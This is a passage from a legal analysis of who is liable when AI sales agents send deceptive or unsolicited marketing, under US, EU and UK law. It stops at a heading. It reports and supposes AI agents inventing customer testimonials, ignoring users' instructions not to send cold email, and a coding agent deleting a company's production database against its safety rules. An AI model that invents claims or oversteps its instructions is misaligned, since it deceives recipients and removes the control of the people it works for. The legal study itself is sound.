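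| LeadClick | Affiliates who advertised LeanSpa | Its staff had seen fake news sites | Which affiliates took part and what their pages said | Liable for deception |
| Paddle | Payment processing | Allegedly, signs that some sellers were dishonest | Which sellers could take payments | $5 million settlement |
| Developer of a sales agent | Finished emails, possibly sent from its servers | Its model sometimes invents claims | Training, safeguards and possibly sending | Undecided |

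### Section 230 and text that a model writes

An online company accused of spreading someone else's lies often relies on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. That section bars courts from treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. This is why a person defamed in a social media post can usually sue the author but not the social network.

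LeadClick tried this defence, arguing that its affiliates had written the fake news. The Second Circuit rejected it. The judges doubted that LeadClick had acted as an interactive computer service in this case. They also found that it had helped develop the deceptive content by recruiting affiliates who used fake news sites and directing changes to their pages, so the content was partly its own. Finally, the FTC was suing LeadClick for its own part in the scheme, not for publishing what others had written.

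An AI developer would have even more trouble with the second point. Under Section 230, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information is a content provider. In the running example, the scheduling company's owner typed "find customers", and the model supplied the Denver dentist, the 40% and the rest of the email. The developer could argue that its model learned to write from other people's text, but none of those people had reported the dentist's results.

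During oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 does not protect AI that generates poetry or polemics, because it produces content of its own. The Supreme Court decided the case without interpreting the statute, so his remark is not a ruling.

The defence would be stronger if the owner had uploaded a fake testimonial and the agent had only copied it into an email. A host that runs another company's model could also argue that the developer was the other content provider, although the host's instructions to the agent might have shaped the lie. An ordinary email carrier that only delivered the message has the best claim to immunity.

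Section 230 also protects users, so the scheduling company could try to invoke it by arguing that the model's developer provided the false information. This is unlikely to work, because the email advertised the company's own product and the FTC would be suing over the company's own marketing, much as it sued LeadClick over LeadClick's own conduct.

### The FTC's 2026 policy on steering and errors

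In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on how the ban on deception applies to companies that market AI systems. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, the FTC reasons that developers have presented their systems as meant to give accurate and useful answers, so a developer may deceive its users if it deliberately steers a system towards another objective without telling them. The FTC's examples include ideological goals and changes made to comply with state AI laws. A developer could avoid this with a disclosure prominent enough to change what users expect.

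The FTC (2026) has not limited the proposal to chatbots, and its treatment of errors could matter for sales agents. Inaccurate output caused by technical limits generally does not raise the same concerns as deliberate steering. However, the law firm Holland & Knight explains in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) that a developer may still deceive users if it misstates how often errors occur, or if the errors result from a design decision to prioritise something users would not expect.

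An invented dentist could fall on either side of that line. If the model filled a gap in its information because it is bad at detecting such gaps, the false claim looks like a technical error. If the developer trained the model to write whatever sells, as El and Zou did in their experiment, the claim may be a design choice. The same false sentence could have both causes, and the recipient couldn't tell them apart.

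The proposed theory also protects the scheduling company that bought the agent, not the clinics that received the emails, because the developer made its claims about accuracy to the company. As a small business, the company could count as a deceived consumer, but a case on its behalf would do little for a clinic that believed in the dentist.

The public could comment until July 31. On August 19, DiResta still described the statement as proposed, and it is unclear whether the FTC has since adopted it. Even a final policy statement would not bind courts. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) criticizes the plan, comparing it to the FTC's 1978 proposal to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers.

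A developer faces a more immediate risk if it makes specific promises about its product. The FTC alleged that Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, claimed 98.3% accuracy although its own tests had found 53.2% on non-academic writing. Air AI, which sold conversational AI to small businesses and entrepreneurs, agreed to a proposed order with an $18 million judgment over unsupported earnings and performance claims, among other allegations. A developer that advertised that its sales agent never invents testimonials would invite a similar case if tests showed that it did.

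Broader public commitments could also become enforceable. Ruberry (2026) reports in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that technology leaders signed a self-regulatory AI accord at the White House on September 29, 2026, a day before the FTC's investigation of AI companies became public. Zweifel-Keegan expects the FTC to watch whether developers keep these commitments. If a developer publicly promised to test its agents for deception and then didn't, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive without deciding who was responsible for any particular email.

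### Ferguson on agents as tools

In September 2026, Ferguson compared AI agents to tools and promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he is chair, Brinsa reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026). He saw no need yet for new laws.

Brinsa, a consultant, offers a counterexample to Ferguson's view that audit trails show supposedly uncontrolled systems doing what someone told them to do. In April 2026 a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the company's production database in about nine seconds. The agent broke its written safety rules but did not exceed its access, because it found a login token that allowed the deletion. The audit trail would show the agent disobeying its instructions. Brinsa still holds the people involved responsible, since someone gave the agent that access or failed to require a second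 confirmation.

Ferguson's remarks have no legal force, and they are easier to apply to the business that uses an agent than to the company that built it. They are consistent with his position on Rytr. If software is only a tool, it is natural to look first to the person who used it, and to hold the toolmaker liable only for some further reason, such as knowledge.

### When no customer intends to deceive

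The FTC's theory in Rytr was that dishonest subscribers wanted fake reviews. The scheduling company's owner wanted customers and never asked for a fake review. If Ferguson's rule requires a customer who intends to deceive, a developer could never be liable under it for a false claim that its agent made unprompted.

The rule can also be read to cover customers who did not intend to deceive anyone. A business can violate Section 5 without intending to, so the scheduling company broke the law when the deceptive email went out in its name. If the developer had reason to know this would happen, it arguably had reason to know that its customer would use the agent to violate Section 5. This reading fits the rule's wording but probably goes further than Ferguson intended, since he wanted to protect developers from liability for uses they had not chosen.

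A court would also have to decide how specific the developer's knowledge must be. Suppose a developer has 5,000 customers, each of whom runs one campaign, and its tests show that 1% of campaigns contain an invented testimonial. It can expect about 50 unlawful campaigns but cannot tell which customers will run them. The clockmaker in *Waltham Watch* knew which licensee was misleading buyers. If courts require a developer to have the same kind of knowledge, it would be safe until a complaint identified a customer, but could be liable if it then left the agent running unchanged.

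The cases on suppliers of misleading marketing material may fit unprompted deception better. In *Regina v. FTC* (1963), a manufacturer supplied a deceptive list price that retailers repeated to their customers. Ferguson himself quoted the FTC's test for such cases, which makes the originator of a misleading statement liable if it has "reason to expect" that the statement may deceive consumers. The test does not depend on whether the business that passes the statement on is dishonest, so if the developer counts as the originator of the fake testimonial, the scheduling company's innocence would not protect the developer.

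The FTC rejected a similar argument about Rytr because its users might have created deceptive material with the tool, but Rytr had not created any itself. That distinction is much harder to maintain with an autonomous agent. Holyoak relied on the fact that users chose the tone, could revise the text and decided whether to post it. The scheduling company's owner did none of these things. The developer can still reply that it has never said anything about a dentist and that its software wrote the email to pursue a customer's goal. But if the software cannot be the author, as Ferguson's remarks imply, the email must be attributed to some person or company, and the owner gave only two words of instructions.

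An unfairness case would not depend on who wrote the deceptive message. As in *Neovi*, the FTC could argue that the developer's own practice, selling an agent that sends unchecked claims, causes the injury. The FTC would not need to show that a customer was dishonest, and the experiments on selling agents would help show that the harm was foreseeable. The case would be strongest if the developer also ran the agent on its servers, because it would then deliver the deceptive message as Qchex delivered the checks. A developer that only licensed its model to another company could say that the other company designed the product and chose its safeguards.

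The outcome would depend heavily on the cost of those safeguards. Suppose one developer's agents send 2 million sales emails a month, and 1% of them describe an invented customer. If one in every 1,000 recipients of those 20,000 emails wastes $600 on software they would not otherwise have bought, the loss is $12,000 a month. A filter that blocks customer stories unless the business has uploaded them might cost $3,000 a month, including the cost of wrongly blocking honest emails, so leaving it out would be hard to justify. Having people read every email for 30 seconds at $20 an hour would cost about $333,000 a month, far more than the loss it would prevent.

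The current FTC is unlikely to bring such a case, at least without clear evidence that buyers were injured. State attorneys general have more freedom, because many state consumer protection laws resemble Section 5 and the FTC's decision to drop the Rytr order does not prevent a state from arguing that a developer should have installed the $3,000 filter.

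## An agent's cold email under European marketing and data protection rules

Unlike the CAN-SPAM Act, European Union law generally requires consent before the first marketing email, so an AI agent can break it with a single message, even if that message is truthful, clearly labelled and easy to unsubscribe from.

In a hypothetical case, a freelance journalist in Berlin lists an email address on a personal website. Someone in Munich has created an agent and told it to earn money by selling research. The agent finds the website, reads several of the journalist's articles, saves notes on them and emails an offer to fact-check the next one for €25. The agent runs on a Californian company's servers and uses another company's model. Agents on iLands sent journalists very similar pitches. As of early December 2026, no European court or regulator appears to have ruled on such an email.

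### Consent before the first email

Article 13 of the ePrivacy Directive covers email sent for "direct marketing", and the EU's Court of Justice reads that phrase broadly. In 2021 it considered advertisements that an energy supplier had placed in people's free email inboxes, where they looked like messages. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 25 November 2021, C-102/20*, a lawyer's summary, the test is whether the advertising has a commercial purpose and reaches users directly and individually. It does not matter whether the advertiser picked the recipients or reached them at random. The rule therefore covers a marketing email that an agent sends to one carefully researched journalist, as well as one it sends to thousands of people.

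Useful content doesn't exempt an email from the rule either, as the court's *Inteligo Media* judgment of November 2025 shows. The case concerned a Romanian legal news site that let visitors read six articles for free. Readers who opened a free account got two more articles a month and, unless they ticked a box to refuse it, a daily newsletter about new laws (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Romania's data protection authority fined the publisher about €9,000 for using the readers' addresses without consent. The court classed the newsletter as direct marketing because it steered readers towards a paid subscription. A pitch that opens with a free correction of someone's article and closes with a price would count too.

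The publisher had more success with the directive's exception for existing customers. Matheson's *CJEU clarifies direct marketing rules under ePrivacy Directive* explains that the business must have obtained the address "in the context of the sale of a product or a service" and may advertise only its own similar products. It must also offer an easy way to refuse when it collects the address and in every email. The court found a sale even though the Romanian readers had paid nothing. According to Chambers' *Relaxation of the rules on direct marketing*, indirect compensation was enough, since the free account served to promote the paid one.

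Even this generous reading doesn't cover the Berlin journalist, who has never bought anything from the agent's user or opened an account. If the journalist had an account with the hosting platform, the user still couldn't rely on the exception, because only the business that collected the address can. The platform could advertise its own similar services to the journalist, but it couldn't let its users' agents use the address.

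The directive guarantees the consent rule only to subscribers who are natural persons. Each country decides how much to protect company addresses. German law requires prior express consent for businesses as well, so the Ohio scheduling company's emails to German dental clinics would have been unlawful without it. Irish law lets a sender email a company until the company objects. It also exempts an individual's work address if the message relates solely to that person's work, an exception not found in the directive. A freelancer in Dublin might therefore have a weaker complaint than one in Berlin.

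| Address | Prior consent under marketing rules | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancer's own address | Required, with some national exceptions such as Ireland's | Applies |
| Named reporter's address at a newspaper company | Depends on the country | Applies |
| General newsdesk address | Depends on the country | Usually does not apply |

A marketing email to any address must not conceal the identity of the sender "on whose behalf" it is sent, and it must give a valid address where the recipient can ask for the emails to stop. This is stricter than the Ninth Circuit's reading of CAN-SPAM in *Power Ventures*, where naming any one of several initiators was enough. If the agent signs as "Leo Ashford" and names only the platform, the journalist still doesn't know who in Munich is selling the fact-check, even if the email discloses that an AI wrote it.

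Article 13 does not specify who is liable for an unlawful email, so liability depends on national law. The Irish regulations apply to anyone who uses an email service to send marketing or causes one to be used. The British regulations, which predate Brexit, forbid a person to transmit a marketing email or "instigate" its transmission. Neither expressly requires the defendant to have acted through "another person", the phrase that makes CAN-SPAM's definition of "procure" hard to apply to AI agents. Someone who tells an agent to find buyers and gives it a mailbox has plausibly instigated the emails it sends, though no tribunal appears to have applied the word to autonomous software.

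The journalist also has a remedy that American recipients lack under CAN-SPAM. The directive requires member states to let anyone harmed by a breach go to court to stop it, and German courts have granted injunctions over a single unsolicited email. Email providers can sue too, but the directive lets member states penalise communications providers whose negligence contributes to breaches. In countries that have adopted such a rule, it might cover a hosting platform that gives every agent a mailbox and ignores complaints.

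### How the GDPR fits in

The journalist's address is personal data, so the GDPR applies alongside the marketing rules. It requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's interests do not outweigh. Before *Inteligo Media*, a sender that met the directive's conditions might still have needed a separate basis under Article 6 of the GDPR.

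The court decided that a business relying on the existing-customer exception in the ePrivacy Directive does not need a separate legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. Under Article 95, the GDPR adds no obligations where the directive already imposes specific ones with the same objective. Reed Smith's *ECJ rules on soft opt-in for freemium newsletters* reads the ruling this way, and ICTRecht's *Inteligo Media* agrees for emails to existing customers.

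By the same logic, the sender of a cold email cannot use legitimate interest to get around a specific rule that requires consent. The GDPR's preamble accepts that direct marketing may be a legitimate interest, and sales software companies often cite this passage, but the agent's email to Berlin is unlawful whatever the result of an Article 6 analysis.

The ruling may still affect the penalty. If the directive alone governs the sending of the email, any fine for lack of consent should come from national marketing law, which may set lower maximum fines than the GDPR or have a different enforcer. However, the court was considering emails within the exception and did not decide what happens to a sender that meets none of the directive's conditions.

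Before it wrote to the journalist, the agent also collected the address, read the articles and stored notes. Article 13 does not regulate those steps, so they need their own legal basis under the GDPR, most likely legitimate interests. That test depends partly on what the person could reasonably expect. A journalist who publishes a work address expects editors and readers to use it. It is harder to argue that the journalist also expects strangers' software to build a lasting profile for sales, particularly if the agent keeps its notes after getting no reply.

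Article 14 applies because the data came from a website, not from the journalist. Whoever is responsible must tell the journalist who they are, why they are using the data, on what legal basis and where they got it. The usual deadline is a month at most, but if they use the data to contact the journalist, they must give this information no later than the first message. A short notice with a link to the details might be enough. An agent that writes its own emails won't reliably include the notice unless the platform adds it automatically. Naming the source could be impossible if the model reproduced the address from its training data instead of looking it up.

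Article 21 gives the journalist an absolute right to object to direct marketing. The sender cannot weigh its own interests against the objection, as it can for some other uses of data, and must stop using the journalist's data for marketing, including any profile it built for that purpose. The first message must also draw attention to this right clearly and separately from other information. If the agent has a lasting memory, it must keep a record of the refusal when it deletes its sales notes. In practice, the operator needs a do-not-contact list that the agent checks before each email, because an agent that only deleted the address could find it again on the same website.

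*Inteligo Media* concerned only the legal basis. A sender might argue that the directive's own rules on identity and refusal displace parts of Articles 14 and 21 as well. That argument is weakest for the source of the data and the profile, which the directive's marketing rules do not address.

The maximum fine for breaching Articles 6, 14 or 21 of the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A platform with a turnover of €40 million could therefore be fined up to €20 million, since 4% of its turnover is only €1.6 million. The Munich user is unlikely to pay anything close to that. The GDPR's preamble suggests a reprimand instead of a fine if the breach is minor or a fine would be a disproportionate burden on an individual.

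Under Article 82, the journalist can also claim compensation, even for non-financial harm, but must prove actual harm. In January 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a man's claim for €500 over one unwanted marketing email because he had shown neither a loss of control over his data nor a well-founded fear of misuse. Someone who received 40 emails after objecting would have a better case. Europe has no equivalent of the fixed $500 per call that makes the American telephone statute expensive for defendants.

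### Who the controller is

Most of these duties fall on the controller. Two parties can be joint controllers if they both help decide why and how to use the data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and must follow its documented instructions.

The user in Munich chose the purpose, selling research, and started the agent. The GDPR's exemption for purely personal or household activities doesn't cover offering paid services to strangers. The difficulty is that the user didn't choose the journalist or know that the agent had collected the address.

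A case about a Lithuanian Covid-19 app suggests that this doesn't matter much. In 2020, Lithuania's National Public Health Centre (NVSC) asked a private company to develop an app for monitoring people exposed to the virus. The company released it, and 3,802 people entered their data, but the centre never completed the purchase. The data protection authority fined the centre €12,000, according to IEU Monitoring, and the company €3,000.

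The centre argued that it had not handled any of the data, but the Court of Justice held in December 2023 that it could still be the controller. Fieldfisher's legal podcast *Bytesize Legal Updates* explains that the centre had commissioned the app for its own purposes and helped to determine how it worked. It did not matter that the centre had never acquired the app or agreed to its release. It would have avoided being the controller only if it had expressly objected beforehand to the release and the resulting use of data.

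In *When EU Data Protection Meets AI Tools*, the legal scholar Elspeth Guild (2024) calls this the first ruling in which the court's Grand Chamber dealt with responsibility for AI tools' use of personal data, although the judgment never mentions AI. That description is generous, because the Lithuanian app asked people questions that the centre had helped to choose, whereas the Munich user has no idea what the agent will collect. Still, the ruling makes it hard for the user to argue in defence that they never saw the address, because an instruction to "earn money by selling research" sets the purpose of the processing, and connecting the agent to email settles an important part of the means.

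A user who told the agent in advance not to email anyone is in a better position, because that instruction resembles the express objection that would have protected the health centre. A user who created a character and left the default settings alone has the best argument for not being a controller, because the platform made most of the decisions.

The hosting platform's terms probably call it a processor that acts on users' instructions. But its role under the GDPR depends on what it does, and Article 28(10) treats a processor as a controller if it breaks the regulation by deciding the purposes and means of processing itself. Renting out server space would not make the platform a controller. It comes closer to being one if it gives each agent a mailbox and a lasting memory, requires the agent to pay for its own computing, and switches on the tools for contacting strangers.

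The court's *Russmedia* judgment of December 2025 strengthens the case against such a platform. Russmedia runs a Romanian classified advertising website. An unidentified user posted an advertisement there that included a woman's photographs and phone number and falsely presented her as offering sexual services. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

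The court held that Russmedia was a controller of the data in the advertisement, jointly with the person who posted it. The main reason, according to the court's press release, was that the advertisement reached internet users only because of the marketplace (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025). Reed Smith adds that Russmedia had set the parameters of publication through the site's design, pursued its own purposes and reserved extensive rights to reuse what people posted. Parties can be joint controllers even if their responsibility is unequal and some of them have no access to the data.

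All of these points can apply to a platform for AI agents. Its software lets the agent reach the journalist and shapes what the agent does. The platform earns money when agents use computing, and some platforms keep records of their agents' behaviour to train future models, as PawLogic plans to. In one respect the platform is more involved than Russmedia was, because its own software chose the journalist and wrote the email, whereas Russmedia's user wrote the advertisement.

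The comparison has limits, because Russmedia published highly sensitive information to the whole internet, while the agent emailed one person at a work address. LexBlog's *CJEU ruling heralded as “landmark” GDPR judgment* urges caution in extending a decision about a severe breach of privacy, and EU Law Analysis (2025) notes that others share this doubt. The duty to screen advertisements before publication applied to sensitive data, so it would not require a platform to check every sales email. However, the finding that Russmedia was a controller rests on the GDPR's general definition, which does not distinguish between sensitive and other personal data.

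EU law shields hosts from liability for content they merely store for others, and platforms usually try this defence first. In *Russmedia*, the court also held that a marketplace cannot use it to avoid its own GDPR duties. An ordinary email carrier is still unlikely to become a controller, because it neither selects recipients nor designs the campaign. According to the preamble to the EU's earlier data protection directive, the controller of data in an email would normally be its originator, not the transmission service.

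If the platform is a joint controller, the journalist can exercise data protection rights against it directly, without finding the person in Munich. One objection should then oblige the platform to stop using the address for marketing through any agent. This would solve the problem that recipients of iLands emails had under CAN-SPAM, where each user might be a separate sender with a separate opt-out.

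The model developer is most likely a processor if it supplies its model to the platform and processes text only on the platform's instructions. It did not set the goal of selling research, and building a model that can write sales emails is not the same as deciding to contact this journalist. If the platform runs the model on its own computers, the developer may not process the journalist's data at all. In that case, the GDPR imposes no duties on the developer for the email, and its preamble only encourages software producers to keep data protection in mind.

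The Lithuanian authority fined the company that developed the Covid-19 app, but that company had also released the app and handled the data. A model developer would be in a similar position if it ran the agent service itself. It is also a controller if it keeps the conversation for its own training, but only for that use. In *Fashion ID* (2019), a case about Facebook's "Like" button on a shop's website, the court limited joint responsibility to the operations that each party had helped to determine. Training on the agent's notes therefore does not by itself make a developer responsible for the sales email.

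### Why an agent cannot be a processor

A user whose AI agent exceeds its instructions may look like a controller whose processor has done the same. In the Lithuanian case, *Case C-683/21, Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (2024), the Court of Justice of the EU held that an authority can fine a controller for what a processor did on its behalf, unless the processor pursued its own purposes, acted incompatibly with the arrangements the controller had made, or acted in a way that nobody could reasonably think the controller had consented to.

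A user whose agent ignored an instruction not to send cold email cannot invoke the second or third exception, because a processor must be a person, a public authority or another body, and an AI agent is none of these. The exceptions require two parties, each of which an authority can hold responsible. If software could be the disobedient processor, the user would escape the fine and nobody would be fined instead.

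A court could attribute the agent's conduct to the platform that runs it. The platform is a legal person, so it can be a processor that departed from the user's instructions, and Article 28(10) might then make it the controller. But Article 28(10) requires the platform to have determined the purposes and means, and nobody at the platform decided to email the journalist. The court would have to treat the platform's design as that decision, much as the court in *Russmedia* relied on the parameters of a marketplace.

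The court could instead treat the agent as the user's own tool. In that case, no processor has exceeded its instructions, so the three exceptions are irrelevant. The user's remaining protection is that a GDPR fine requires intent or negligence.

The Court of Justice explained that requirement in *Deutsche Wohnen*, decided the same day as the Lithuanian case. A Berlin property company had kept tenants' data longer than it should have. According to PwC's *ECJ*, it is enough that the controller "could not have been unaware" that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it knew it was breaking the law. Management does not need to have known about the breach or taken part in it. *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Administrative Fines* (Pingen, 2024) adds that a company can be fined for a breach by anyone acting on its behalf.

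The user in Munich did not know about this email, but knowingly gave a money-making agent a mailbox with no check on whom it contacted. If the authority examines that decision rather than the email alone, negligence looks easy to establish, since EU rules on marketing email date from 2002. It would be harder to prove against someone who had banned cold email, tested the ban and had no reason to expect the agent to ignore it.

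Fault is also easier to show against a platform that has received complaints, because the platform can see what its agents are doing across many accounts. A developer's general knowledge that models sometimes send spam would matter only if the developer were a controller or had breached a duty that applies to processors.

*Deutsche Wohnen* shows that a company's response can greatly affect its penalty. In June 2026, a Berlin court upheld the fine but cut it from €14.5 million to €900,000. Lauwereys (2026), in *Deutsche Wohnen data fine applauded by German regulator despite big reduction*, reports that the court gave the company credit for cooperating and working on a compliant system.

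Careful instructions are less useful against a claim for compensation. A controller avoids paying only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the harm. In the *juris* case of 2024, a German lawyer kept receiving advertising from a legal database company after objecting to it. The company blamed a staff member for not following instructions. The Court of Justice held that a controller cannot escape liability simply by pointing to the failure of a person acting under its authority. A user who blamed an AI agent for not following instructions would be making a weaker version of the same argument, and it is hard to see why that would succeed.

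### Britain's avatar calls

The UK has kept its own versions of both sets of rules. Its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has already fined companies for marketing calls that used recorded voices. People thought they were talking to "Jo, Helen or Ian" from the UK, but call centre workers abroad were selecting and playing recordings of voice actors, according to the ICO's *Warning over robo calls as energy firms fined half a million pounds* (2025).

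The ICO fined Home Improvement Marketing £300,000 and Green Spark Energy £250,000. An overseas call centre made 2.4 million calls for Home Improvement Marketing in three months, and Green Spark Energy was responsible for 9.5 million, according to Decision Marketing's *ICO fingers two rogue energy firms for ‘robo call’ blitz*. The fines were equivalent to 12.5 pence and 2.6 pence per call. The calls led to 274 and 497 complaints respectively, or roughly one for every 8,800 and 19,000 calls. A regulator that relies on complaints could easily miss an agent that sends a few hundred emails.

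In July 2026, the ICO fined two more home improvement companies a total of £370,000. One of them, Thermotech Wall and Loft Surveys, had made 575,000 calls in six months to people on the UK's do-not-call register. It often used avatar software through overseas call centres, according to the ICO's *Two home improvement companies fined £370,000 for nuisance calls targeting vulnerable people* (2026).

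The case against Home Improvement Marketing is the most useful for deciding who is responsible. In its *Home Improvement Marketing Ltd monetary penalty notice*, the ICO held the company liable for having "instigated" the automated calls, even though the call centre made them. Outsourcing the work and using someone else's software did not protect the company. It never responded to the ICO's provisional findings, so nobody tested how far "instigated" extends.

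People chose the clips in these calls and the companies had ordered the campaigns, so none of the calls came from an autonomous AI agent. The rule the ICO applied also concerns "recorded matter", which describes an actor's recording better than speech that a model generates during the call. If a tribunal held that AI speech is not recorded, the caller might need to meet only the looser rules for live calls. The EU directive avoids this problem because it covers automated calling systems "without human intervention", a phrase that fits an AI agent better than a call centre worker choosing clips.

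The ICO published a report on AI agents in January 2026, but the report is expressly not guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*. The ICO planned to follow it with industry workshops, updated guidance on automated decisions and joint work with other regulators. In May, the ICO (2026) told the government that it would also produce dedicated guidance on agentic AI and a code of practice on AI in 2026/27. Guidance on who is the controller when an agent picks its own contacts would be particularly useful. Meanwhile, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 raises the maximum fine for unlawful marketing from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

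### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would revise parts of the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive. The member states' governments agreed on their position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the European Parliament has not yet agreed on its own. Duball (2026) reports in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* that the responsible commissioner hopes for Parliament's position in the first quarter of 2027, while a parliamentary adviser expects the talks to run past February. The three institutions can negotiate a final text only after Parliament has a position. The existing rules remain in force until they adopt that text, as the transatlantic business group EACCNY notes.

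Judging by published accounts, the Digital Omnibus will probably do little for senders of cold email. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes changes to the ePrivacy rules on cookies but none to the consent requirement for marketing email. The Commission also wanted to narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data, so that information would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. The member states' governments rejected this. The narrower definition would hardly have helped the user in Munich, whose agent held the journalist's name and address, though it might have helped a model developer that received only text from which the platform had removed every name.

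## Laws that bar the defence that the AI acted by itself: Utah, California and a federal draft

Two US states have barred businesses from defending their AI agents' marketing by arguing that the AI acted by itself. Utah's ban dates from 2024 and covers consumer protection cases, while California's has covered civil lawsuits since January 2026. Neither law specifies who is liable once that defence is unavailable. A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would make companies that provide agents liable for some of what the agents do, but mainly to the agents' own users.

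### Utah's consumer protection rule

The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) bars the defence that generative AI "made the violative statement" or "undertook the violative act", or that someone used it to further the violation. The rule applies to every statute that Utah's Division of Consumer Protection administers and enforces. It does not cover federal claims under CAN-SPAM or the TCPA, or ordinary negligence lawsuits. The rule first appeared in the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149*, the 2024 Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, and *S.B. 226* re-enacted it in 2025 with nearly the same wording.

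Utah defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data, is designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer, and produces unscripted output with little or no human oversight. An agent that only pitches to businesses, like the one that emailed the dental clinics, may fall outside that definition. Utah's rule would then leave open whether the deployer could argue in its defence that the AI acted by itself, but it would not create that defence.

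Suppose instead that the scheduling company sells a reminder app to patients in Utah, and its agent promotes the app with a testimonial from an invented patient. The division could bring a case under any of its statutes that bans the false claim, and the company could not defend itself by saying that the software made the patient up. But if the statute requires knowledge, the division would still have to prove it. The rule doesn't settle whether the company "knew" something that only its agent had written.

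The rule has no penalty of its own. According to Orrick's tracker of AI laws, existing penalties apply, meaning those in the statute the business broke. The chapter's own fines, up to $2,500 per violation, matter mainly for its separate disclosure duties. A supplier must tell a person who clearly asks that they are dealing with AI, and members of licensed occupations must say so without being asked in high-risk conversations, such as those giving medical advice. If ten patients asked the agent whether it was human and it said yes each time, the fines could reach $25,000. A court can also make the business give up money it received through the violation. Anyone who disobeys an order faces up to $5,000 per violation.

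In 2025 Utah added a safe harbour that stops the division from enforcing the disclosure duties against a business if its AI clearly identifies itself as AI at the start of a conversation and throughout. It covers only those duties, so it would not excuse the invented patient.

### California's AB 316

Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote California's Assembly Bill 316, spoke of cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide (*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, from Krell's office, 2025). The bill had little to do with marketing. The final Assembly vote was 78 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025).

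California's law applies when a plaintiff sues someone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed them. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), the defendant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Public.law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines AI much more broadly than Utah's law does, as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. A sales agent easily qualifies, whether it writes to consumers or businesses.

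This wording could cover all three candidates for liability. The scheduling company used the AI, the model's developer built it, and a hosting platform that adapted the model probably counts as having modified it. An email provider that only delivered the messages did none of these things, but it would have little need to blame the AI.

Mondaq calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", and defendants can indeed still dispute causation and foreseeability, raise other affirmative defences and offer evidence that someone else was at fault. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the Senate amended it on September 2, 2025, a week before the final vote, to clarify its effect on such defences and evidence.

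For the scheduling company, the arguments sort roughly as follows:

| The company's argument | Under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The agent invented the dentist by itself | Barred |
| Nobody could reasonably have expected it to | Allowed, as evidence on foreseeability |
| The clinic would have bought the software anyway | Allowed, as evidence on causation |
| The developer should have caught the problem in testing | Allowed, as evidence of another party's fault |
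| The email was not the company's statement | Unclear |

### What the plaintiff still has to prove

Suppose a clinic in Sacramento pays $600 for the scheduling software because of the Denver dentist's testimonial, finds out he does not exist, and sues the company for negligent misrepresentation. AB 316 stops the company from arguing that the agent acted by itself, but the clinic must still prove everything Moffatt had to prove against Air Canada, including a duty of care, carelessness and a financial loss. The clinic could still lose if the company had tested the agent thoroughly and reviewed a sample of its emails.

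A clinic that only deleted the email has no such claim, and removing a defence does not give it a claim. AB 316 also does not let the journalists and academics who received iLands pitches sue under CAN-SPAM over a missing postal address.

California's ban on deceptive email fits better because it lets recipients sue. Whether AB 316 applies to such a claim may depend on whether a misleading subject line counts as "harm" when the recipient lost nothing.

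AB 316 also gives courts no formula for dividing blame. If the first clinic sued both the scheduling company and the developer, they could still blame each other, though they couldn't argue that the AI acted by itself. A jury might put 80% of the fault on the developer for releasing an agent that often invented customers, or 80% on the company for letting it send 1,000 emails without checking them. Baker McKenzie (2026) therefore advises companies throughout the supply chain to document who is responsible for what.

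Baker McKenzie also expects product liability doctrines to matter, including those on defects, component parts and failure to warn. A model developer could argue that it supplied a sound component and that the agent service designed the finished product. The clinic has a more basic problem, because it lost $600 and product liability law mainly concerns physical injury and property damage.

Foreseeability will probably cause the most argument. A company that says nobody could have expected the invented dentist will want to explain how independently the agent worked, which comes close to the barred defence. Courts will have to distinguish the two arguments. The experiments on selling agents would weaken the company's claim that this was unforeseeable.

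The last row of the table raises a more technical difficulty. An affirmative defence is a reason why the defendant should escape liability even if the plaintiff proves their case. "We did not make that statement" instead denies part of the plaintiff's case. AB 316 preserves any "other" affirmative defence, which suggests that the legislature considered the barred argument an affirmative defence too. On that reading, the company could still deny that the email was its own statement. But AB 316 also provides that the defendant "may not assert" that the AI acted autonomously, and a court could read those words as barring the denial too, at least where autonomy is the only reason for it. The second reading would make the law considerably more powerful.

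Congress left a similar gap in 2000, when it passed the E-SIGN Act on electronic contracts. Under the Act, a contract isn't invalid merely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". If a clinic replied to the email and the AI agent signed it up, the scheduling company could not escape the contract just because no employee took part. But a court would still have to decide whether the agent's act counted as the company's. Courts had given little guidance by June 2026, when Baker McKenzie wrote that few US decisions explicitly mentioned AI agents.

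### The AI AGENT Act

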